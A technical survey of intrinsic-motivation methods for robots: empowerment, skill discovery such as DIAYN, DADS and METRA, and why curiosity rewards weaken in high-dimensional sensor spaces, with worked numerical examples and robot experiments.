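H(Y) is the entropy of Y, or how uncertain Y is, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X. Suppose a gripper makes one of four movements at random, and each leaves it in a different place. Four equally likely places give 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the movement removes all of it, so the mutual information between movement and place is 2 bits. If the robot's camera can only distinguish left from right, the mutual information between movement and camera reading is just 1 bit.

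Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005. It is the largest mutual information that a robot could achieve between its actions and what it senses afterwards:

E(s) = max_{p(a)} I(A; S′ | s)

A is an action, or a sequence of actions that the robot commits to in advance, and S′ is the sensor reading at the end. The maximum is over all probability distributions on A. In information theory, this maximum is called a channel capacity. The channel here is the world, which carries information from the robot's motors to its sensors.

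When each action has one certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes, because the maximum occurs when all of them are equally likely. A gripper in free space with 4 distinguishable outcomes has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If it holds a cube, it can also put the cube in various places, and if this raises the number of outcomes to 16, its empowerment is 4 bits. A robot rewarded for empowerment would therefore learn to pick up the cube even without a task that requires it. Salge and colleagues compare this to most people's preference for owning a corkscrew even when they have no bottle to open.

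Outcomes count toward empowerment only if the robot can reliably cause them and can sense them. If the cube is slippery, each command might select one of eight pairs of outcomes, with chance deciding between the two. All 16 outcomes still occur, but knowing the command leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome, so empowerment falls to 3 bits. Subtracting this uncertainty also protects empowerment from the noisy-TV problem, because a remote-controlled television adds at most 1 bit, for whether the picture changed, however many pictures there are.

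Salge and colleagues call empowerment a complement to curiosity, because it ranks states whose dynamics the robot already knows and gives the robot no reason to investigate the rest. It also measures only what the robot could do, so a gripper can hold the cube indefinitely and keep its 4 bits of empowerment. If the task is to shut the cube in a box where the gripper can no longer move it, a reward for empowerment discourages the robot from completing the task.

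### Why empowerment is hard to estimate in a large body

The first demonstrations used a small maze, in which the agent could move in four directions or stay put. Five steps allow 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences of actions, and a computer can try them all and count the squares they reach. If a humanoid had only three choices for each of its 61 joints, a single step would allow about 10^29 combinations.

Counting outcomes is not enough when they are noisy. The standard method for estimating empowerment, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts with equal probabilities for all actions. It measures how much each action's outcomes differ from the average outcome, shifts probability towards the more distinctive actions, and repeats until the estimate settles. With continuous sensor readings, each of these measurements is an integral that the program has to approximate by sampling. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015)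 proposes a replacement on the grounds that the standard algorithm requires too much computation to run on a working robot. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) also treats true empowerment as an ideal that practical methods often only approximate. In 2013, Salge and colleagues knew of very little work with real robots beyond a proof of principle on an AIBO robot dog.

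Continuous readings also make the definition harder to apply. A perfect sensor could distinguish infinitely many positions, which would make the capacity infinite. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) keeps it finite by adding noise to the sensor, and makes it computable by treating the dynamics as linear near the agent's expected course. Its formula also includes a matrix that selects which parts of the future state count. This choice could be decisive for a humanoid. If the robot can distinguish 100 positions of each of its 61 joints, posture alone can contribute up to 61 × log₂ 100, or about 405 bits. The cube adds only 2 bits, so the designer has to decide that it matters more than posture.

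### DIAYN: rewarding behaviour that a discriminator can recognise

Skill discovery makes the estimate manageable by replacing the enormous set of action sequences with a small set of skill codes. Given a code z, a policy π(a | s, z) produces a skill, which is a behaviour lasting many time steps. The best-known method is DIAYN, which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues introduced in *Diversity is All You Need* (2018). It maximises I(S; Z), the mutual information between the states the robot visits and the code. They point out that this amounts to maximising the empowerment of an agent whose only actions are its skills.

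At the start of each trial, the program draws a code at random, say number 3 of 8, and keeps it until the trial ends. The policy acts with the code as an extra input. A second network, the discriminator q, receives each state the robot visits, but not the code, and estimates how likely each code is. The reward at every step is

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that code, here 1/8. The discriminator trains to guess better and the policy trains to be easier to guess, so the two cooperate. If the discriminator can do no better than chance, it gives the true code a probability of 1/8 and the reward is 0. A probability of one half earns 1.39 nats. Certainty earns log 8, about 2.08 nats, and no behaviour can earn more.

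This ceiling is the method's main weakness on a complex body. Suppose the robot stands still in all eight skills, which differ only in the angle of its left elbow, in steps of 5 degrees. With an accurate joint sensor, the discriminator can give the right code a probability of 99%, which gives a reward of 2.07 nats. Learning to walk in eight directions could add at most 0.01 nats per step, and while the robot is learning, its falls would make the skills harder to tell apart and reduce its reward.

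Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a slight difference in states is enough to distinguish two skills. To counter this, they also reward each skill for acting as randomly as possible, which makes similar skills overlap unless they move further apart. But the skills only have to move far enough that the randomness no longer makes them overlap. If random commands shift the elbow by about a degree, skills that hold it 5 degrees apart can still be distinguished.

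DIAYN keeps all codes equally likely. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC, 2016), learned how often to draw each code. It drew the codes for the most distinctive skills more and more often, so the other skills got no practice and VIC ended up using only a handful.

In simulation, a two-legged "half-cheetah" trained with DIAYN learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to flip and to fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, though none of its skills took it in a straight line. The researchers then trained a higher-level policy to take the ant through five waypoints, with a sparse reward, by choosing a new skill every 100 steps. This policy did better than VIME and two standard algorithms that didn't use skills. It did better still when the discriminator received only the ant's centre of mass instead of all 111 numbers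 in the ant's observation, because the skills then had to differ in where they took the ant.

### DADS: rewarding predictable skills

A planner needs to know where a skill will lead, and a skill that the discriminator can recognise may still end somewhere different each time. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, therefore reward predictability along with diversity. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) sorts these methods by the evidence that identifies a skill, which is the final state for VIC, every visited state for DIAYN and the change from one state to the next for DADS, as Sharma and colleagues' method is known. DADS maximises the information that the code gives about the next state when the current state is already known:

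I(S′; Z | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | s, Z)

H(S′ | s) is large when different codes lead to different next states, and H(S′ | s, Z) is small when each code leads reliably to the same one. The agent trains a forward model of its own skills, q(s′ | s, z), and rewards itself by comparing the prediction for the current code with the average prediction for L codes drawn at random:

r = log [ q(s′ | s, z) / (1/L) Σ_i q(s′ | s, z_i) ]

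If the robot's latest step is eight times as probable under its own code as under the average code, the robot receives a reward of log 8. Flips receive a smaller reward because the landing is hard to predict. The half-cheetah still learned to run in both directions, but it no longer had an incentive to flip.

On the ant, repeated runs of one DADS skill stayed much closer together than those of one DIAYN skill, even when DIAYN's discriminator and DADS's skill model both used only the ant's horizontal position. The agent can also plan with the skill model. It predicts the reward of several sequences of skills, carries out the first skill of the best sequence for a number of steps, and plans again. The ant could reach new goals this way without further training, and it got closer to them than a model-based algorithm trained on those same goals. When the reward was sparse, an ordinary algorithm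 that received the goal's position never learned to navigate, while planning with DADS skills worked for goals up to about 20 metres away.

Sharma and colleagues also found that a higher-level policy could steer the ant to goals with DADS skills but not with DIAYN skills. This result is less favourable to DIAYN than the waypoint experiment, though the two teams used different tasks. Predictability does not solve the elbow problem, because eight small twitches in different directions can be just as distinct and predictable as eight walks. The restriction to horizontal position guarantees that the skills travel.

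### METRA: rewarding distance

Mutual information depends on whether two behaviours differ, but not on how much. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) replaces it with the Wasserstein dependency measure, which takes distance into account. The paper defines the distance between two states as the fewest time steps the robot needs to get from one to the other. This works for camera images, where comparing pixels is a poor measure of how different two situations are.

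METRA learns a representation φ, which turns each state into a short list of numbers, together with a policy that moves through that representation in the direction given by the code z. For the simulated humanoid, both φ(s) and z are points in a plane. The objective is to maximise

E[ Σ_t (φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t))ᵀ z ]

subject to

‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for all states s and s′ that are one step apart.

Each term of the sum is the reward for one step, and over a trial the terms add up to the total distance the robot has travelled in the direction z. Because one step can cover at most 1 unit, two states n steps apart can be at most n units apart in the representation. If z has length 1, a skill that only bends the elbow to a new angle, which the robot can do in 5 steps, can receive a total reward of at most 5 in a trial. A skill that keeps walking for 200 steps can receive up to 200, whereas under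 DIAYN the two skills could receive the same reward.

The representation φ has only a few dimensions, so training makes it encode whatever takes the robot longest to change. On a walking robot this tends to be its position on the floor. The representation mostly leaves out leg poses, since the robot can move between any two of them within a few time steps.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments, three of which supplied only colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. They used eight training runs per environment and did not restrict what the agent could observe. METRA was the only method to discover varied locomotion in the image-based quadruped and humanoid, and the researchers knew of no earlier skill-discovery method that had learned locomotion from images. Agents trained with exploration rewards, including ICM, RND, ensemble disagreement and APT,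 failed to cover the space even when the agent was an ant with 29 state variables and no camera. The researchers attribute this to the endless combinations of joint angles and positions, which let an agent keep finding new ones without going anywhere. A higher-level policy that used METRA's skills also had the best or nearly the best score on five later tasks.

The image-based robots had one form of help, a floor coloured so that they could work out their location from the picture. The main score for locomotion measures how much ground a robot covers, so a humanoid could do well by rolling.

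Park and colleagues list several limits of METRA. Distance in φ is the same in both directions, but the time needed to travel between two states may differ by direction. A humanoid can fall over in a moment but may need much longer to get up, and METRA has to use the shorter time. The simplified objective favours behaviour that moves in a straight line through the representation, which may reduce variety. The learning algorithm also makes few updates per step of experience (one for every 16 steps on the image-based quadruped and humanoid), so it may use more experience than it needs. Park and colleagues did not test METRA in environments whose rules change over time.

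### A mutual-information account of METRA

*Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) argues that mutual information can explain most of METRA's success, which had seemed to show that mutual information was the wrong objective. METRA's constraint formally applies to every pair of successive states, but its training procedure uses a single penalty weight for all pairs, which only keeps the average squared distance at 1. Under this looser constraint, training φ is approximately the same as contrastive learning, which makes each movement match its own code better than it matches other codes. Contrastive learning maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between codes and transitions.

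The reward for the policy is different. The mutual-information bound would give

(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀ z − log E_{z′}[ exp((φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀ z′) ]

where z′ is a code drawn at random. METRA keeps only the part before the minus sign. The other part discourages exploration, because it grows with the length of the movement whatever its direction. For codes that are directions in a plane, a movement of length 1 in exactly the right direction earns 0.76 under the full formula, and a movement of length 3 earns only 1.41. Under METRA they earn 1 and 3.

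Zheng and colleagues used this analysis to build a simpler method, called contrastive successor features. It matched METRA on six continuous control tasks, both in exploration and in later tasks, so METRA's results are no reason to abandon mutual information. But the new method also needed the modified reward to do well, which supports Park and colleagues' criticism that rewarding skills only for being distinguishable gives an agent too little incentive to explore.

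### Separate codes for separate parts of the state

When a single code selects the skill, each skill specifies what the whole body does. A humanoid might have one skill that waves the left arm while walking north and another that waves the right arm while standing, but none that waves the right arm while walking north. *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Stone and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driver whose skills each change speed, steering and headlights together, which makes it very hard to switch on the lights without swerving.

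Their method, DUSDi, divides the state into N factors and gives each its own code. If each code has k values, the robot learns to respond to kN settings and can combine them in k^N ways. With separate codes for the left arm, the right arm and the legs, and eight values for each, 24 settings yield 512 combinations. The objective is

Σ_i [ I(Sⁱ; Zⁱ) − λ I(S^{¬i}; Zⁱ) ]

where Sⁱ is the i-th factor, Zⁱ is its code and S^{¬i} is the rest of the state. In practice two discriminators try to guess each code, one from the matching factor and one from everything else. The robot earns reward when the discriminator with the matching factor succeeds, and pays a smaller penalty when the other one does. Hu and colleagues keep λ below 1, and set it to 0.1 in their experiments, because some factors can't change alone. A robot that pushes one object with another has to move both, and a full penalty could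 teach it to leave them where they are.

A reward that sums 2N terms is noisy, so DUSDi learns a separate value function for each code and sums these functions only when it updates the policy. A higher-level policy can then change one code without changing the others. In four simulated settings, including a two-legged walker and a robot in a realistic 3D simulation, the higher-level policy learned later tasks significantly better with these skills than with those of other methods.

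The approach stops a difference in the elbow from counting as a difference in the legs, but it needs a state that someone has already divided into factors. With camera images, another learning method has to find the factors first. The division also suits headlights and steering better than the limbs of a robot that has to balance, since swinging an arm shifts the torso and changes what the legs must do. Within each factor, tiny differences can still earn nearly the full reward, because the reward for each code is capped at log k.

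### Skill discovery on real quadrupeds

Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, ran skill discovery on physical D'Kitty robots, which are small and four-legged with 12 degrees of freedom. The original DADS discards its experience after each update, so training it on hardware would take too long. Their off-policy version reuses stored experience, corrects for the older policy that produced it, and recalculates the rewards with the latest skill model. In simulation, it needed as little as a quarter of the data the original did.

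The robots trained in a walled area of 4 by 4 metres, where motion-capture cameras tracked their position. Each code was a pair of numbers between −1 and 1. The policy received 43 readings, but the skill model predicted only horizontal position, so the robots could earn reward only for moving across the floor. A trial ended early if a robot tilted more than about 25 degrees. This cut off further reward, so training favoured staying upright.

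Training took 20 hours over three days, including maintenance, and produced about 300,000 samples, or a little over eight hours of movement at ten steps a second. The robots learned to stay upright within the first hour. After five or six hours they had a regular gait but little control over direction, and after about 16 hours they could reliably move in different directions. In 20 test runs with randomly chosen skills, a robot travelled 2.17 metres in 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.59, and fell once. It could also plan a route to a marked box by combining skills, without further training.

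The robots needed a lot of help from people, who set them upright after falls, tightened screws and replaced motors. To avoid collisions, the researchers stopped using the second robot partway through. As the remaining robot learned to travel farther, they shortened the trials from 200 steps to 60 to keep it inside the walls, and the shorter trials began to harm learning. The reward was still rising when they ended the experiment.

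Six years later, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, trained entirely in simulation, using 4,096 copies of the Unitree A1, another quadruped with 12 degrees of freedom. They trained 100 skills with a DIAYN-style reward and varied the discriminator's inputs. Their own design uses three discriminators that predict the same skill code from different groups of sensors. One uses linear and angular velocity, another uses the direction of gravity relative to the body, and the third uses joint angles and speeds. The reward is the average of their three scores, so 100 motionless poses can receive at most two thirds of the maximum, because the velocity discriminator cannot distinguish them.

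To measure coverage, the researchers ran each skill for 20 seconds and divided the range of each velocity and gravity reading into 50 bins. The table shows the average share of bins that the skills reached.

| Input to the discriminator | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Velocities | 42.9% |
| Velocities and gravity direction | 49.6% |
| All 33 motion readings | 22.2% |
| Three discriminators, one for each group of sensors | 58.7% |

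The discriminator with all 33 readings shows the elbow problem in practice. Its reward rose fastest, but in most of its skills the robot stood still in different poses. The extra sensor channels gave the robot more easy ways to make its skills recognisable. The design with three discriminators covered 9.1 percentage points more than the best single one, a relative gain of 18.3%. The coverage measure leaves out the joints, so it doesn't count variety of posture. It also treats each reading separately, so it can't show whether the robot combined, say, fast turning with fast walking.

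Cui and colleagues then ran the skills on a real A1. They describe the skills as reliable on the robot but give no measurements of distance or falls, which rules out a direct comparison with the D'Kitty's result. Their reward also included penalties for bouncing, tipping, collisions and high motor torque, and these penalties steer the robot towards orderly movement before any skill emerges.

### Steering discovery with human labels

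In nearly all these systems, the designers decided in advance which differences between behaviours should count, by showing the discriminator only the robot's position, dividing the state into factors or grouping the sensors. Methods from 2026 use labels from people to make that decision during training. *COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) argues that unguided discovery often produces useless or harmful skills because it explores everything equally. Distinctness is therefore a poor guide to usefulness, and a larger body has more useless ways to be distinct.

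COLLIE starts from METRA's reward and multiplies it by a weight w(s) that reflects human preferences:

r = w(s) (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀ z

A person watches short clips of the robot and labels each one good, neutral or bad. For each new state, the program finds the nearest labelled state of each kind in the representation φ. It turns the three distances into probabilities that the state is good, neutral or bad, then uses them to average the values 2, 1 and 0 into a weight. A state right beside a good example, 2 units from the nearest neutral one and 3 from the nearest bad one gets a weight of 1.80. If the good and bad distances are swapped, the weight is 0.20, so the same movement gets a ninth of the reward. The method needs no extra network to learn the preferences, and the program requests labels for clips from regions with few labels.

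The labels spread correctly only if states that are close together in φ are about equally desirable. Luan and colleagues encourage this by keeping successive states close, since desirability usually changes little from one step to the next. This does not guarantee that all close states are equally desirable, and a fall can take a robot from a good state to a bad one within a few steps. The researchers also prove that a classifier based on these distances has at most about twice the lowest possible error, but the proof applies in the limit of many labels, while the method is meant to work with few. In their experiments, on both state readings and images, COLLIE's skills avoided hazards and did nearly as well on later tasks as skills trained with perfect guidance.

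If people only rate behaviour from bad to good, the robot could still fill its repertoire with slightly different ways of running. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) instead ask people to label the kind of behaviour, such as running or jumping, or to mark it "irrelevant". A network learns to predict these labels, and the method reserves an equal share of the skill codes for each relevant kind, so that the easiest kind can't take up most of them. At first the robot is rewarded only for diversity and state entropy, and the reward for relevance grows as labels come in. In simulation, the half-cheetah learned to run and backflip, and a one-legged hopper learned to hop forwards and backflip.

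Labelling behaviour as "running" takes much less work than designing a reward for running by hand, and one set of labels can shape many skills. But the labels are still outside information about what the robot should do. If "good" means moving towards a goal, as it can in COLLIE, the reward depends on a task and is no longer purely intrinsic. Hussonnois and colleagues also simulated the human feedback with a program, so their experiments don't show how well the method works with people who hesitate or disagree. The list of relevant kinds of behaviour is fixed before training starts, so a useful behaviour that nobody listed counts as irrelevant.

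## Why curiosity weakens as sensors are added

When Cui and colleagues gave their discriminator all 33 motion readings, the robot mostly stood still in different poses. Extra sensors can also weaken curiosity, even though each one gives the robot more to predict. They can dilute the reward from the channels that matter, make all states look about equally different from one another, or add readings on a different scale. A robot with thousands of sensors may still lack one that detects what it needs to explore.

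### Dilution of the interesting channel

Suppose a robot rewards itself for ensemble disagreement. Its models disagree by σ_j about the j-th sensor channel, and the reward is the norm of the whole list:

r = ‖σ‖ = √(Σ_j σ_j²)

The robot has 10 touch channels and 200 others. While the gripper moves through empty space, the models' predictions are identical for each touch channel and differ by 0.1 for each of the others. The reward is √(200 × 0.01), or 1.41. When the gripper presses on an object, the difference rises to 0.3 for each touch channel, and the reward rises by about 20%, to 1.70. With 2,000 other channels instead of 200, the same contact raises the reward by only about 2%, from 4.47 to 4.57.

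The robot can easily get a 2% gain in other ways. Moving through empty space earns as much as touching the object if it raises disagreement about the 2,000 other channels from 0.1 to just over 0.102. With 200 channels, the movement would have to raise disagreement to 0.12. Leaving out the square root would change the size of the rewards but not the ranking of actions.

Iten, Proshkin and colleagues make this criticism of rewards that combine all uncertainty into one number in *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction* (2026). They point out that a gripper a centimetre above an object and a gripper pressing into it are in nearby states, but only the second can teach the robot about grasping. Their method computes a separate norm for each type of sensor and adds the norms with adjustable weights. Even with equal weights, this would turn the 2% gain in the example into 21%. Tinker, Doya and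 Tani also separate the robot's observation into vision, touch, proprioception and two voice channels in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025).

The example assumes that contact affects only the touch channels. Dilution comes from sensors whose readings are unrelated to the contact, so it is smaller if the cameras also record the object moving and the joint sensors register its resistance.

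### Distances that become nearly equal

Some novelty rewards, such as APT, treat a state as new when it is far from its nearest neighbours among earlier states. This only works if some states are clearly farther away than others. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved that under broad conditions the difference disappears as dimensions are added. (Each sensor reading is one dimension.) Let D_min and D_max be the distances from a new point to the nearest and farthest of a fixed number of stored points. If the variation in distances shrinks towards zero relative to their average, then for any ε above 0,

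P[D_max ≤ (1 + ε) D_min] → 1

In simulated data, the effect appeared with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

The table shows how this happens when each reading is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The last row has as many readings as the joints and touch sensors of the *HumanoidBench* robot. The last two columns give the reward, log(1 + distance), for distances one standard deviation below and above the average.

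| Readings | Average distance | Standard deviation | Reward for a near state | Reward for a far state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 4.08 | 0.24 | 1.58 | 1.67 |
| 1,495 | 15.8 | 0.24 | 2.81 | 2.83 |

The far state earns more than twice as much reward as the near one when there are two readings, but only about 1% more when there are 1,495. Random variation in training could easily hide a difference that small.

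A real robot's readings are not independent, which helps keep the distances between its states meaningful. Beyer and colleagues note that if all readings rise and fall together, the points lie on a line and distances stay meaningful however many readings there are. Distances can also stay meaningful when the points form tight clusters. A robot's joints, touch sensors and cameras respond to the same few physical events, so its states vary in far fewer than 1,495 independent ways. But in one of Beyer and colleagues' examples, the distances converge even though every dimension is correlated with every other.

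Nearly equal distances can also still put the states in the right order. Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse Revisited*, therefore ask how often noise changes which state is nearest. Suppose a robot returns to a state it has visited before, and its memory also contains a state where the door is open. Let Δ be the true squared distance between these two states, d the number of readings, and σ² the variance of Gaussian noise on each reading. For large d, their formula gives the probability that the earlier visit still looks closer than the open door as

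P ≈ Φ(Δ / √(12dσ⁴ + 8σ²Δ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the open door changes five readings by 1 each, Δ is 5. With noise of standard deviation 0.3, the robot picks the right neighbour about 99% of the time when it has 10 readings, 66% when it has 1,495, and 52% when it has 150,000, roughly the number in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. At 52%, the robot can hardly tell a familiar state from a new one.

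If Δ grows more slowly than √d, the choice of neighbour approaches a coin flip, and if it grows faster, the choice becomes almost always correct. Vandaele and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the neighbours were right even though the nearest and farthest points were at almost the same distance. Adding a thousand sensors would therefore help the robot recognise new door positions if they all respond to the door, but would make this harder if none do.

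### Sensors in different units

A forward-model reward adds up squared prediction errors from sensors whose readings may be in radians, metres per second and newtons, so the choice of units affects what the robot explores. Recording a joint angle in degrees instead of radians multiplies its squared error by about 3,300, even though the robot predicts the angle equally well.

*NASDAQ* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier method that trains a network to predict the next raw observation. The average prediction error at the end of training was 0.16 or less on four simple simulated bodies, but 139 on a humanoid and 272 on a running dog. A few readings, which tended to be those with the widest ranges, caused most of the error, so training concentrated on them at the expense of the rest. The study is about learning tasks efficiently, not curiosity, but in a curious robot the same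 few readings would dominate both the training of the forward model and the reward.

The usual remedy is to rescale each reading using its running mean m and running standard deviation s:

õ = (o − m) / s

*RLeXplore* (2024) found that this generally gave steadier training and better final performance than scaling by minimum and maximum values. Random Network Distillation (RND) was among the methods that gained most. Without rescaling, the output of its fixed random network may carry very little information about the input.

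But rescaling changes what counts as novel. A touch sensor that produces only faint electrical noise gets the same spread as a joint that swings through its full range, so rescaling can add to the dilution and to the noise in distances. The running mean and standard deviation also change as the robot learns. Suppose a door has barely moved, so its hinge angle has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01 radians. A nudge to 0.05 radians becomes a reading of 5. After much practice, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.3, so a wide-open door at 1.8 radians also becomes a reading of 5. If the RND predictor learned the right output for 5 during the early nudges, RND gives the wide-open door a low novelty score the first time the robot sees it.

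### Variables the robot cannot sense

Better scaling can't help if no sensor registers the important change. On many doors, pressing the handle releases the latch but doesn't move the door. If the robot senses only the door's position, a pressed handle looks the same as an untouched one, so the robot gets no novelty reward for completing half of the task.

Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, studied agents that try to spread their visits evenly over observations because they can't see the true states. In the extreme case, every state produces the same observation. All policies then score equally well on variety of observations, including one that never goes anywhere. More generally, they prove that

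H(S) ≥ H(X) − H(X | S)

where H(S) is the entropy of the true states the agent visits, H(X) is the entropy of its observations, and H(X | S) is the average randomness of the observation when the true state is known. If a faulty sensor produces 16 equally likely readings at random, and the robot's other readings never change, H(X) is 4 bits. But H(X | S) is also 4 bits, so the observations guarantee no exploration at all. This is a version of the noisy-TV problem. If designers know how noisy each sensor is, they can subtract an estimate of H(X | S) from the reward.

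Subtracting noise doesn't reveal a handle that the robot can't observe directly. *How to Explore with Belief* (2024) proposes that the agent use its observations to estimate which hidden states it may be in, then seek variety among those estimates. With a door, the robot could infer the angle from the position of its hand on the handle and the resistance the hand meets. If the handle affects none of the robot's sensors, the robot still has no basis for an estimate.

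### The curiosity state

Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity-Driven Learning of Joint Locomotion and Manipulation Tasks*, tried to solve the problem directly by giving the curiosity module only a few relevant variables. Their four-legged robot has wheels for feet, balances on its hind wheels and uses its front legs as arms. In simulation, it learned to push a door open, pull one open with hooks on its front wheels, and move a package from a table to a bin.

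Each task had one sparse reward. For doors, the robot received 1 at every step while the hinge was between 1.5 and 2.1 radians (about 86 to 120 degrees), and for the package it received 1 while the package was in or above the bin. The policy for push doors used 59 numbers, of which 53 described the robot's own body and previous commands and 6 gave the current and initial positions of the handle. RND ignored these and used a separate *curiosity state* of five numbers:

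- For doors, the angles and speeds of the hinge and handle, and the robot's distance from the handle.
- For packages, the package's velocity in three dimensions, its distance from the bin, and its distance from the robot's camera.

Distances were capped so that the robot could not earn novelty rewards by driving away. The curiosity module could use the handle angle, which the simulator supplied but the real robot can't sense directly, because the robot needs the module only during training.

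The researchers ran each method ten times per task and counted a run as successful if the final policy completed the task in more than 25% of trials.

| Reward in addition to standing and smoothness terms | Push door | Pull door | Package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse reward and RND on all observations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dense rewards | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse reward and curiosity state, weight 100 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
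| Sparse reward and curiosity state, weight 200 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Sparse reward and curiosity state, weight 300 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The curiosity state was the only approach that worked on all three tasks, and it worked over a threefold range of weights. Each weight was run ten times on each task, so the differences between weights could easily be due to chance. The approach was also unreliable, failing in 13 of the 30 runs at a weight of 100, though a run takes only an hour on one graphics card and is easy to repeat. The best policies succeeded in 99% of push-door trials, 92% of pull-door trials and 99% of package trials.

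The robot received dense rewards for moving a wheel towards the handle, turning the handle and opening the hinge, and similar rewards for the package. These rewards beat curiosity on push doors, with ten successes out of ten. Schwarke and colleagues call the reward design naive and say it took about as much effort as their own method, so its zero successes elsewhere don't show that a more careful design would fail.

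RND's failure on all observations fits the argument that too many channels weaken curiosity, but missing information could also explain it. Schwarke and colleagues suggest that 59 numbers may have been too many to explore in reasonable time, and that the observations lacked important variables such as the handle angle. The curiosity state fixed both problems. Testing RND on all 59 observations plus the handle angle, or on the handle's position alone, would help to show how much each problem contributed to the failure.

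### How the robot learned

With the sparse reward alone, the robot learned to stand and then did nothing. With the curiosity state, successful push-door runs went through four phases. The robot first learned to stand, then played with the handle, which increased its intrinsic reward. Next it opened the door slightly while still moving the handle. Finally it reached the angle that earned the task reward, then improved at opening the door as its intrinsic reward fell. In the package task, the robot pushed the package around the table, learned to grip it between its front wheels, wiggled it, and moved it closer to the bin. Most runs found the sparse reward in the first half of training.

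Schwarke and colleagues found that normalising the curiosity state was crucial, because otherwise large speeds kept the intrinsic reward from fading properly. They noted that the changing mean and standard deviation distort the measure of novelty, but saw no harm to exploration. Normalising the reward itself did not help, because the standard deviation of the reward shrinks as the robot grows familiar with the door. Dividing by it makes the reward large again, so the robot's curiosity does not fade. Practice varies, and *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) describes an RND agent that normalises both its inputs and its rewards.

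Besides curiosity rewards, the robot earned rewards for keeping its body high and upright and its legs straight, and penalties for high torque and jerky movement. In the package task, it also lost reward for moving the package fast, although package velocity was part of the curiosity state. To compensate, the researchers cut the standing and smoothness terms to a tenth of their strength for the first 1,000 of 2,000 training updates, then restored them gradually. To stop the robot from throwing the package, they also ended a trial if the package touched neither the table nor the front wheels while away from the bin.

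The real robot then opened a push door more than 15 times in a row and delivered a package more than five times in a row. It lost its grip on the package once but quickly recovered it. The robot used visual markers to locate the door, package, table and bin, and the door tests took place in one lab. The real robot had no hooks, so the researchers didn't try pull doors. These trials show that policies learned through curiosity in simulation can work on hardware, but all the exploration took place in simulation.

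### Task knowledge and learned features

Limiting a robot's curiosity to a hinge and a handle gives it a strong hint about what to do. Under Belikov's strict definition, this reward isn't intrinsic, because it uses a hinge angle read directly from the simulator. Someone also has to choose new variables for each task, as Schwarke and colleagues did for the package.

The curiosity state still gives the robot less guidance than a dense reward would. It specifies which things to vary but not which values are good, so nobody has to know that the handle must go down before the door can open. It also allows different solutions, and the robot learned to hold the door open in a variety of poses. This compromise suits an engineer who knows which objects matter but not how to handle them. It is much less useful for a robot whose future tasks are unknown.

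Later work has reused the idea with other hand-picked variables. Katayama, Koda and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs*, trained a 24-centimetre humanoid to walk on rough ground. Without RND, the robot barely lifted its feet, apparently to avoid falling, despite a reward for lifting them. The researchers gave RND the positions of both feet and 117 ground-height measurements, to encourage the robot to try different foot positions on each kind of terrain. This curiosity state has 123 numbers, more than the full set of observations that failed on the doors. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a curiosity state evidently doesn't have to be tiny to be useful.

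Learned features require less knowledge of the task. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Episodic Memories for Robot Exploration of High-Dimensional Sensory Spaces* (2019), Schillaci, Pico Villalpando and colleagues note that earlier studies of curious robots often avoided the problem by using a very simple sensory space, such as hand position. Schillaci's team instead trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. A simulated farming robot moved a camera over plants and measured its prediction errors as distances between these compressed descriptions. The robot had only two motors, and the team trained the autoencoder beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show whether a complex robot could learn good features while it explores.

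Novelty rewards can also use distances between learned features. Aubret and colleagues report that one such method, APT, which uses a nearest-neighbour estimate, considerably sped up later learning on a standard set of simulated control tasks. *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (2021) applies the same kind of estimate to images, using an encoder with random weights.

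Learned features can also omit relevant parts of the environment. Representing a door handle that fills only a few pixels barely reduces an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the inverse-dynamics features of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module may leave out the whole door. Compression also doesn't guarantee more informative distances. Vandaele and colleagues tested six common methods for reducing the number of dimensions. Under the conditions that made nearest neighbours random, most of the methods got worse as dimensions were added, though more data delayed the failure for some. No encoder can recover a variable if the sensor readings contain no information about it.

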